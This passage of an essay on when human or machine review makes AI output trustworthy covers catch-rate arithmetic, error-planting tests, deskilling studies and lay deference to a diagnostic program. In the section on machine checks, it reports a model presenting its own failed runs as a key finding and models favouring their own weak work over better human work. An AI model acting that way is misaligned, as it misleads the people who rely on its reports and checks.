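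Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee decided in May not to advance it, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee, which oversees the process, decided in June not to act on it for the time being. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. For now, a lawyer who faces AI evidence offered without an expert has to rely on the existing rules. One of them requires evidence that a process "produces an accurate result",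 but the committee notes that it sets a much lower threshold than the test for experts.

### Asking an author to explain the work

A conference that selects mathematical papers faces a different challenge. AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, according to the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). STOC responded with experimental rules for 2027. Authors may use AI, but each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five papers.

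The video is evidence that at least one person understands the paper well enough to present it. That person can vouch for what the result means and can probably answer questions about it later. Lackey requires nearly the same of experts, though the conference requires it only of authors. Fabiola could still announce her teams' results to the press, but someone who had worked on the proof would have to appear in the video.

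A good explanation is weaker evidence that the result is right. Mathematicians have given clear and sincere talks about proofs that later turned out to contain errors, and an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. A live discussion would be a better test, since a stranger could ask why a lemma needs a certain assumption, but it would take much more time. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, so even ten minutes of questions for each would take more than 275 hours.

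The rule can also exclude results that are certainly true. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, nobody could have explained on video why it works, although Lean had checked every line. Excluding such a result is reasonable for a conference, whose audience comes to learn ideas, but would make no sense for an engineer who only needs to know whether the theorem holds.

The Leiden Declaration addresses a related matter, human authorship. Readers can question a paper's named author, who can correct or withdraw the paper. But a name alone is mostly a promise to answer for the paper, and a person can make that promise without understanding any of it. STOC's rule calls for the author to show some understanding while the conference can still reject the paper.

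## Working out how much a human check adds

How much a reviewer's signature adds to a machine's result depends largely on her catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that she would detect. This rate, how often the machine is right, and how often she rejects correct results are enough to calculate what her signature adds.

### The arithmetic of a sign-off

Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and a reviewer passes 98 per cent of its correct results and catches 60 per cent of its errors. Out of 1,000 results, 900 are correct, and she passes 882 of those. The other 100 are wrong, and she lets 40 of them through. She therefore passes 922 results, and the chance that each is right is 882 ÷ 922, or about 95.7 per cent.

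This is an application of Bayes' rule, which says how probable a claim is once some new evidence is in. Let *a* be the machine's reliability, *p* the share of correct results that the reviewer passes and *c* her catch rate. Then

P(right | passed) = *ap* ÷ [*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)].

If another reviewer catches only 5 per cent of errors, the probability that a result she signs is correct is 0.882 ÷ (0.882 + 0.095), or about 90.3 per cent. Her signature adds 0.3 of a percentage point to the confidence that the machine's record already justified. The two reviewers would be hard to tell apart by watching them work, since both sign more than nine results in ten.

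The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the review, the odds that a result is right are 9 to 1. A pass multiplies them by *p* ÷ (1 − *c*), which is 0.98 ÷ 0.40 = 2.45 for the first reviewer and about 1.03 for the second. A reviewer who caught just 2 per cent of errors would have a multiplier of exactly 1. Her approval would add no assurance, because she would reject right and wrong results at the same rate.

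A second reviewer with the same rates as the first multiplies the odds by 2.45 again if her errors are independent of the first reviewer's, raising the odds from 22:1 to 54:1 and the probability from 95.7 to 98.2 per cent. If she passes exactly the same results as the first reviewer, she adds nothing. Most second reviewers fall somewhere in between, because the errors that got past the first reviewer are probably harder to catch. If the second reviewer catches only 20 per cent of those, the probability rises to 96.4 per cent.

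The value of a check also depends on what happens to the rejected results. Suppose the machine answers yes-or-no questions and the reviewer reverses every answer she rejects. With the machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, she corrects 60 errors per 1,000 answers and spoils 18 correct ones, a clear gain. With a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, she corrects 6 errors and spoils about 20 correct answers. The answers she passes are then 99.6 per cent accurate, but overall accuracy falls to 97.6 per cent. At her rates, reversing answers helps only if the machine is right less than about 96.8 per cent of the time. With a better machine, she should send the answers she doubts for a further check instead of reversing them.

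### Estimating a catch rate by planting errors

An organisation can't calculate a reviewer's catch rate from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed. To measure the rate, it can plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices.

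A hospital could mix 50 reports with known errors into a reviewer's usual work and remove them before anyone acts on them. If she catches 30, her estimated catch rate is 60 per cent. With so few planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 72 per cent, so in the earlier example the probability that a passed result is right would be between 94.2 and 96.9 per cent. The hospital should also count the correct reports she rejects, because a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything.

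The planted errors need to resemble the machine's real ones. The best source is its past mistakes, from cases where the correct answer later became known. If staff make errors up, they will tend to invent the kind that people make and notice, and the test won't include the strange errors that worried Rathkopf and Heinrichs.

Planted errors should also be rare, because people miss more of what they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Reviewers will therefore catch a larger share of errors in a test where half the reports are wrong than in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Catch rates may also fall as machines improve, because reviewers will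 see fewer errors.

An organisation that can't plant errors can have two people review the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests that the first reviewer catches 75 per cent of errors and that the 30 found are out of a total of 40. But this assumes that the reviewers' successes are independent. If both find the obvious errors and both miss the subtle ones, the real total is higher than 40 and the first reviewer's real catch rate is lower than 75 per cent.

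### What experiments find about people reviewing machines

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. These experiments provide little evidence about today's systems, but they remain the broadest evidence on the general pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

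The result depended on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task can probably judge better when to rely on the machine. When the machine was better than the people, the combination tended to be less accurate than the machine alone, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that human review will make such a machine safer.

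Later experiments distinguish two ways a reviewer can fail. She can accept wrong advice, which lowers the share of errors she catches, or override correct advice, which lowers the share of correct results she passes.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the first kind of failure in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases to diagnose, along with a language model's recommendations. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent and the other 84.9 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could ignore the recommendations. If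 the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice the average across all six.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found a larger effect among the general public. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and many of them could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. People who consulted it adopted about 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. At those rates, a person's sign-off on an answer from the machine that is right 90 per cent of the time would raise the probability that the answer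 is right only to 91.3 per cent. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback helped, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

Shaw and Nave's participants were solving puzzles for a small payment, so their catch rate of about 20 per cent isn't an estimate for radiologists or engineers. But professionals who review long queues of mostly correct outputs also work in less than ideal conditions. Using the assistant made participants more confident even when it had misled them, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for a measured catch rate.

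People can also fail to benefit from right answers. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the descriptions directly, language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some users didn't tell the model about important symptoms, while others received a correct suggestion and did not adopt it. Only the second group overrode good advice, but both problems show why a hospital shouldn't assume that a model will perform as well with users as it does when tested alone.

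Professional forecasters have the same difficulty, although they know far more about hurricanes than Bean's participants knew about medicine. On average, their departures from DeepMind's model have made hurricane track forecasts worse. Human review of a strong machine can still be worthwhile if the work is well organised, as in the MASAI trial, where radiologists working with AI found more cancers and spent less effort reading scans.

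### A team's record as one sign of reliability

A person and a machine show *complementarity* when together they make fewer errors than either makes alone. The pair identifying birds showed it, but the pair judging hotel reviews did not. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that a record of complementarity is evidence that a team is reliable, but only one piece among several.

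One argument extends computational reliabilism from the machine to the team of doctor and machine. On this view, a patient is justified in accepting an AI-assisted diagnosis if the doctor and the system, working together in a specified way, form a reliable process. If the team has often been more accurate than either member alone, that suggests each corrects some of the other's mistakes.

Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, because a team that always defers to a perfect machine would be perfectly reliable even though the person can't improve on it. It isn't sufficient either, because a person who is wrong half the time and a machine that is wrong 45 per cent of the time could together be wrong 40 per cent of the time, which is better than either alone but still too often for patients to rely on. An overall gain can also hide losses for some groups of patients. And the record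 covers past cases, so it may stop being a good guide when the developer updates the machine or the users change their habits.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán therefore also ask whether the team is predicting the right thing, whether anyone has tested it under the intended conditions, whether users are trained, and who monitors the results. One of their examples is Clarice, a forensic examiner who compares voices in recorded robbery calls with interviews of suspects. She and her software are both accurate and usually agree, so working together barely improves on the better of the two. Every extra round of comparison also takes scarce time and needs documentation that will stand up in court. The laboratory can be highly reliable without much complementarity because it uses the software only under validated conditions and has colleagues review the work.

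They also propose weighing the gain against its cost:

net gain = (error of the better member − error of the team) − *λ* × cost.

Here *λ* is the smallest improvement that the institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose the doctor alone is wrong in 12 per cent of cases, the machine in 10 per cent and the team in 7 per cent, and teamwork takes six extra minutes per case. The team improves on the machine by three percentage points, or half a point per extra minute. A hospital short of doctors might reasonably set *λ* higher than that, and it should publish the value it chose.

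This is a sensible way to treat a team's record, but a long list of unweighted signs makes the patient's decision only slightly easier. A catch rate gives her a number, but only for the kinds of error that somebody planted. A hospital could collect both if it recorded the doctor's judgment before the doctor saw the machine's. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán point out that nobody can establish complementarity without such records, and many hospitals keep only the final diagnosis.

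### Losing the ability to check

A catch rate measured this year may overstate next year's, because people who rely on a machine get less practice doing the task themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. After four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, their doctors did some examinations with it and some without.

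The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

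The study was observational, so something other than the AI could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months also seems short for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they might start to pay attention differently within weeks.

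In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also lower than the 28.4 per cent they had found unaided in the earlier period. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a heavier workload or healthier patients would have lowered both later figures, whereas deskilling should mainly have lowered the one without AI. The study is a good reason for hospitals to measure their doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI made these doctors worse.

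Trainees may be at greater risk because they might never acquire the skill. The best evidence comes from schools. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but then did 17 per cent worse on an exam that everyone took without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, so how people use a machine seems to matter a good deal.

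Reviewers' loss of skill can go unnoticed while the machine works well. Suppose the machine in the earlier example improves from being right 90 per cent of the time to 95 per cent, while its reviewer's catch rate falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Passed results are then right 95.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than before. But if a faulty update later cuts the machine's reliability to 80 per cent, passed results will be right only 83 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent at the old catch rate. An organisation that wants human review to protect against such failures has to keep its reviewers in practice, for instance by having them do some cases without the machine, and keep planting errors to check that the practice is working.

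### Masullo's draft and its machine-assisted readers

Reviewers now use AI themselves, so a human signature may depend partly on what another machine noticed. Mathematicians saw how quickly this can work on 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, responded with *Hurried Announcement* (2026), in which he posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, had been reading the draft closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good".

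About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. According to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), which draws on a summary by the mathematician John Baez, readers thought a key calculation was probably wrong and another inference failed. The part that should have stated and proved the main theorem was still a placeholder. Conrad said the manuscript was being heavily revised.

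This case does not show that the AI models outperformed Conrad. He had given extensive comments on the proof, and nobody has published a list of the errors he had already found. Masullo had worked on the proof for about 12 years and planned to spend roughly another year revising it. According to 财联社, he said that it was not fit to submit or circulate and that he knew it contained many errors. A reader could also notice without AI that the main theorem is missing.

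The episode is also weak evidence about the models' catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the draft contains. Nobody knows how many of the reported problems were false alarms either. A mathematician who blogs as Persiflage doubted Masullo's claims but was also unimpressed by the AI analyses that people sent in, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix (Persiflage 2026, *Initial Thoughts on RH*). If a model objects to every long proof, its objection to this one is no evidence that the proof fails.

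Readers can check a model's objection themselves. If a model flags an inference on one page of a 940-page proof, a number theorist can read that page and judge the inference in much less time than it would take to read the rest. If the objection is wrong, she loses perhaps an afternoon. She can't do anything similar when a model finds no problems, because there is no particular page to check. Before giving that result any weight, she would need to know how often the model misses errors in proofs of this kind. Machine reviewers with unknown catch rates are therefore useful for finding errors, but people shouldn't rely on them to rule errors out.

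### When a machine check is independent enough to count

A company might have one AI model review another's work, or a busy reviewer might paste a model's report into the same model and ask whether it is correct. Evidence from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, suggests that asking a model to check its own report is risky.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results by hand, and no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on average than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference will tend to approve its own weak work and may reject a person's correction of it.

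An earlier round of the tests included an error that a quick review would probably have missed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return any answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The finding would have seemed plausible and rather interesting to anyone who read only the write-up. To catch the error, a reviewer had to look at the runs and ask why so many were blank.

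Other researchers have found similar preferences. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favour their own judgments, and those of other models in the same family, even after researchers allow for real differences in quality. The reason is unclear. Models may prefer familiar text, or they may treat a certain style as good, and so both write in it and rate it highly.

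By contrast, an experiment in *The Quiet Bundling* found that two coding agents did not rate code more favourably when its label named their own company's product. The agents rated 25 pieces of code with randomly chosen labels, such as "Claude", "Codex" or "a human programmer". Because the labels were random, the experiment couldn't show whether an agent favours code that it actually wrote. If such a preference comes from style, hiding the author's name won't remove it.

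When deciding whether a machine check counts, the size of the overlap in errors matters more than its cause. The relevant figure is the share of the first model's errors that the checking model catches. Suppose a model's work is right 90 per cent of the time. As a checker, it passes 98 per cent of correct results and catches 60 per cent of errors in work by people, but only 10 per cent of its own. When it passes its own work, the probability that the work is right rises only to 90.7 per cent. A company that had tested it only on human work would expect 95.7 per cent.

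So the company should plant errors the first model is known to have made, and compare the second model's catch rate on them with its catch rate on other errors of similar difficulty. If it catches a much lower share of the first model's errors, the two models probably share a blind spot. Choosing a model from another developer makes this less likely but, as with the biologist's two chatbots, doesn't rule it out. The second model should also work from the original data, without access to the first one's conclusion. In Epoch's example, a model given only the write-up could have marked every sentence correct.

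A check is more independent still if it uses a different kind of method. An elegant style doesn't affect whether Lean's kernel or the independent proof checkers accept a proof, and a laboratory measurement of a protein doesn't depend on what any network learned. Such a check is usually worth more than checks by several more language models.

The same test applies to a person who reviews with a machine's help. If she has the model that wrote a report check it, and signs whenever the model finds no errors, she will catch about as many errors as the model catches in its own work. If she uses the model to find suspicious passages and then checks those against the original data, she may catch more errors than either would alone. Her signature looks the same in both cases, so anyone relying on it should ask which model she used, what material it was given and what she checked herself.

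## Deciding as a layperson how far to defer

Most people who receive a machine's result can't plant errors to see how many a reviewer catches. Suppose Joan has a routine blood test, and a program that reads laboratory results reports that she probably has an overactive thyroid. A doctor at her clinic reviews and signs the report and suggests that she start taking a drug to slow her thyroid. Joan doesn't know what her hormone levels mean, and she can't learn enough to judge them before she has to decide whether to take the drug.

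In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone in Joan's position can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Experts can judge one another by their own opinions on the subject, but a layperson has none that she can rely on. Hardwig had called a layperson's trust blind, and Goldman thinks it needn't be. He compares the layperson to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. Joan can similarly ask whether the program had the information it needed and how often it is right.

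### Goldman's evidence, applied to a machine

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might have: the experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, agreement from other experts, and appraisals of the experts' competence.

Joan can't follow an argument about hormones, but Goldman thinks she could still learn something by watching two experts debate. If one readily answers every objection and the other keeps getting stuck, the first probably knows more. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, replies that a coach can train people to answer confidently even when they have nothing to say. Language models make this problem worse because they can answer almost any objection fluently within seconds. Even an honest explanation can be hard for a layperson to assess. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, points out that a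 physician could explain a cancer treatment in enough detail to justify it, but the patient would probably lack the expertise to see that it was justified. An argument is most useful to Joan when it mentions something she can look up, such as a normal result from last year.

Agreement helps only if the sources are at least partly independent. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip explains Goldman's point that someone who repeats whatever another person says adds no evidence. Lackey answers that human experts do check one another's work to some extent, so their agreement is rarely worthless. Nobody can assume this about two programs. Ross recommends developing several opaque models with different designs and training data, and seeing whether they reach the same answer. That is good advice for a hospital, but Joan cannot find out what data two programs share. She would do better to ask for a different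 kind of test, such as a scan of the gland.

People already know how to use licences and degrees, which are appraisals by other experts. Ross argues that patients trust doctors because institutions certify them and can take the certificate away. A machine's equivalents are a regulator's approval, a certificate, or a hospital's decision to buy it after running its own tests. Ross admits that the institutions that certify people earned their trust over a long time, which those for AI haven't had. Ross tentatively suggests measuring an AI model's history in epochs, which are passes through its training data, instead of years. This seems mistaken, because the number of epochs doesn't measure how the model performs on new patients, let alone how often the certifiers approve bad models. Even so, a certificate is probably the evidence that Joan can use most easily, because somebody else has done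 the technical work. She only needs to find out who issued it and whether they tested the program on patients like her.

A track record is the best evidence if Joan can get it. Worsnip describes an objection from Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen that checking whether an expert has been right requires another way of knowing the truth, and anyone who has that hardly needs the expert. Goldman's reply is that some claims become easy to check later. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Hurricane forecasts can be checked in the same way, but Joan can't check thyroid diagnoses like this because she never learns what happened to the other patients. The clinic could follow up those patients and publish the results.

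Testers can run a program on thousands of old cases, which no doctor would have time to work through, but the results apply only to that version of the program and that task. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* warns against a "fallacy of composition", in which people conclude that a system is good at diagnosis in general because it does well at one task, such as finding pneumonia on chest scans.

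### When the maker employs the voucher

The interests behind a machine's outputs are those of the people behind the machine. Benjamin Lange suggests in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human authorities, because they operate without social or economic pressure. Joan's program has no salary to protect, but the company that made it decides which errors to fix and which test results to publish. The company's employees may also be the only people who know the program well enough to vouch for it.

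Guerrero studies situations like this, in which an expert knows much more than a layperson, both know this, and their interests differ. His examples include salespeople, politicians, and a doctor who wants a patient to accept that a bad outcome was just bad luck. He argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to cases like asking a stranger for directions, where the speaker has no reason to mislead anyone. Burge's principle, that people may accept what others tell them unless they have reason for doubt, works well enough for directions but is little help to Joan with a sales representative, whose job is itself a reason for doubt.

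Guerrero also separates questions that are easily confused, such as whether someone is an expert, whether she believes what she is saying, and whether the claim is likely to be true. The maker's engineers are experts on the program and may be sincere, but they may still have persuaded themselves that it is better than it is.

The value of someone's assurance that a program is good depends on how much more often they would give it for a good program than for a bad one. Suppose Joan first thinks the program is as likely to be bad as good. An independent tester approves 90 per cent of good programs and 10 per cent of bad ones, so the tester's approval changes the odds that the program is good from 1:1 to 9:1. A company representative praises 98 per cent of his firm's good programs and 90 per cent of its bad ones, so his praise changes the odds only to about 1.1:1.

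Joan should take the representative much more seriously if he admits that the program does badly on pregnant women, because he had a reason to keep quiet about it. His employer also matters less if he can point to evidence that outsiders can check. Alpöge works at Anthropic, whose model helped produce the Riemann proof, but anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, so this is hardly a reason to doubt the theorem.

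### Preemption and the track-record argument

Even if Joan decides that the program is reliable, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinions about her thyroid. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons on the question, an idea called preemption. Popowicz (2019), in *Epistemic Authority, Autonomy, and Humility*, traces preemption to Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On Zagzebski's view, if the program is an authority for Joan, the report should be her only reason for believing that her thyroid is overactive, and she should disregard any other reasons for or against it.

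There is a good argument for always deferring to a more reliable authority, though doing so sounds extreme. Suppose an authority answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 70 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions they disagree 320 times. The authority is right in 285 of those disagreements and the layperson in 35. If the layperson always defers, she gets 950 answers right. If she instead follows her own opinion in a fifth of the disagreements, chosen roughly at random, she gains 7 correct answers and loses 57, which leaves her with 900. Overriding the authority improves her accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are correct.

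A perfectly rational person could give her own opinion the small weight it deserves. Worsnip notes that real people tend to be overconfident, so they may do better to give their own opinions no weight. He finds this especially plausible when someone is not competent to assess the evidence, like an untrained person who tries to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet. Joan would make much the same mistake if she tried to interpret her hormone levels.

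Lackey objects that preemption would require people to accept obvious absurdities. If the program reported that Joan had a prostate tumour, she would be right to ignore it. Worsnip thinks this objection is weaker when nearly all the experts agree, because well-established science can sound absurd. But a single program is more like a single expert than a consensus, and neural networks sometimes make errors that no person would make. Joan should therefore keep enough of her own judgment to notice when an answer is ridiculous.

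*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies another tension. A layperson has to use evidence to identify an authority, but is then supposed to believe things on its authority. Joan can set aside her opinions about her thyroid but not her reasons for trusting the program, because those are her only reasons for deferring to it.

### Lange's total evidence view and epistemic heed

Philosophers disagree about whether a program can be an authority. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that some AI systems qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". On his account, an authority is better placed to provide reliable knowledge, which doesn't require having beliefs. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that large language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. The dispute makes little difference to how far Joan should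 believe the report, since the program's error rate is the same either way. But the lack of accountability is a good reason to want a person involved, because Joan can't complain to a program or make it explain itself.

Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but rejects preemption for them, because he thinks three familiar objections to it are even stronger when the authority is a machine.

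- An authority may not have considered everything that a layperson knows. Users who are impressed by a machine's record may wrongly assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- People can get stuck with a bad authority. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves, whereas machines give fewer signs that something is wrong.
- Someone who gives up her own reasons may get none in return. A doctor who drops her diagnosis in favour of an unexplained one no longer has any medical reasoning to build on.

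AlphaFold2 gives a confidence score for every part of a structure it predicts, and chatbot answers often express uncertainty, so the objection about warning signs is somewhat overstated. Users need evidence that these signs are accurate, just as patients need evidence that a doctor's hesitation is a reliable warning.

Lange instead proposes a total evidence view, on which users weigh a machine's answer as one reason alongside their others. In practice, a user should defer unless the question is outside the area where people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't account for.

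This procedure is closer to preemption than its name suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, Joan defers and never weighs her own opinion against the program's. That is a strength of Lange's rule, because the layperson in the example above gets 50 fewer answers right by weighing their own opinion. Lange also thinks few current AI systems have both a good enough record and the ways to detect failures needed to justify this sort of deference.

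Other philosophers propose "epistemic heed", mainly for a future AI that is better than people at everything. They worry that people who always defer will lose the ability to make good decisions, which is part of living well. They think people should reason about a question as far as they can, compare their conclusion with the AI's, and try to understand any difference, leaning towards the AI's answer where it is clearly superior. One objection is that thinking about a question first doesn't make the final answer more correct. Defenders reply that reasoning for yourself is good for you, just as walking is even when you could drive. This is a sensible reason for a medical student to attempt a diagnosis before looking at the program's. Joan has much less reason to practise, because she will probably never need to diagnose a thyroid condition again.

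### A fact that the program lacks

Now suppose Joan takes large daily doses of biotin, a vitamin that people buy for their hair and nails. Biotin can interfere with some thyroid tests and make a healthy gland look overactive. Joan read on the packet that she should mention the tablets before a blood test, but she forgot to. The program received only the laboratory results.

Under the simple form of preemption, Joan would disregard the tablets, which is clearly wrong. Suppose the odds that a reviewed report is correct are 22 to 1, as in the earlier example with the machine and the better reviewer. Suppose also that 1 per cent of patients with correct reports take this much biotin, compared with 30 per cent of patients with incorrect ones. Taking the tablets into account divides the odds by 30, to about 0.7 to 1, so the report is more likely to be wrong than right.

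Defenders of preemption can avoid this result by allowing facts about a source's credibility to defeat its authority. Lange mentions that Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann do this. In Goldman's example, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed and hear someone describe the passing cars. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. The blindfold removes your reason to believe the speaker, though it is not evidence about the colour of any car. Joan's tablets likewise remove her reason to believe the report. On this version of preemption she should stop deferring. She should also stop under Lange's rule, because she has a reason that the program didn't take into account. Epistemic heed helps her less. It could lead her to ask what information the program used, but she has no judgment of her own about hormone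 levels to compare with the report.

Suppose instead that Joan takes no biotin but feels well, and the program doesn't know how she feels. Feeling well is evidence about her thyroid, not about the program's credibility. If patients with correct reports are half as likely to feel well as patients with incorrect ones, the odds that her report is correct fall from 22:1 to 11:1. Joan should count this evidence under the total evidence view, but ignore it under strict preemption.

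The total evidence view is right that Joan's feeling well should count. However, she doesn't know how much it should count, and if she takes it as proof that she is healthy, she will do worse than if she had ignored it. She should tell her doctor that she feels well and let him judge what difference it makes. By contrast, her impression that the hormone level "doesn't look all that high" deserves no weight. A layperson can have facts that a machine lacks, and she should make sure they are taken into account, but preemption is right that she should not trust her own interpretation of technical evidence.

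### How sure is sure enough?

Whether Joan should act on the report also depends on what she stands to gain or lose. Let *p* be the probability that the report is right, *G* the gain from acting on it if it is right, and *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, both compared with not acting. Acting is worthwhile if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *L* ÷ *G*.

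Joan should act when the odds that the report is right are greater than the loss if it is wrong divided by the gain if it is right.

If she starts the drug now and the report is right, she avoids going untreated for a few more weeks. If the report is wrong, she takes a drug she doesn't need, which can in rare cases cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. Suppose she considers the loss 15 times as great as the gain.

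| What Joan knows | Odds that the report is right | Start the drug now? |
|---|---|---|
| The program's report, which nobody has reviewed | 9:1 | No |
| The good reviewer has signed the report | 22:1 | Yes |
| As above, and she feels well | 11:1 | No |
| As above, but she takes biotin instead of feeling well | 0.7:1 | No |

Strict preemption and the total evidence view lead to different choices in the third row, because Joan's feeling well brings the odds below 15:1 only under the total evidence view. If the loss were only five times the gain, Joan should start the drug under either view.

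Like Schmidt and Blatt, Ross thinks the stakes matter. One of Ross's tests for using opaque AI is whether the benefits of success are greater than both the loss from failure and the loss from not doing the task. Taken literally, this test leaves out how likely failure is. Joan's loss is 15 times her gain, so she could never act on the report, even if it were right 9,999 times in 10,000. Comparing the odds that the report is right with the ratio of loss to gain avoids this problem.

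The ratio of 15 is for Joan to choose. Her doctor can tell her how often the drug causes harm, but he has no special knowledge of how much she would mind it. Worsnip makes a similar point about public policy. An epidemiologist can say how a virus spreads, but that doesn't make them an expert on how to balance infections against children's education. Joan should defer to her doctor on how likely each outcome is and decide for herself how much it matters to her, though he can help her imagine outcomes she has never experienced.

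The rule compares only acting now with not acting. Joan can often do something better than either, such as stopping the biotin for a few days and repeating the test. She will also know the odds only roughly. If she can only place them between 5:1 and 50:1, she can't tell whether to act at a ratio of 15, and she has a good reason to ask for another test.

### Does a layperson need an explanation?

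Ross thinks that a layperson can be justified in relying on an AI system she doesn't understand, because people already rely on experts this way. A doctor could make her reasoning fully clear to a patient only by giving him something like a medical education. Patients instead trust doctors because institutions check their competence. Ross concludes that transparency is mainly a way to establish that a system is trustworthy, and that we can do without it if we can establish trustworthiness another way.

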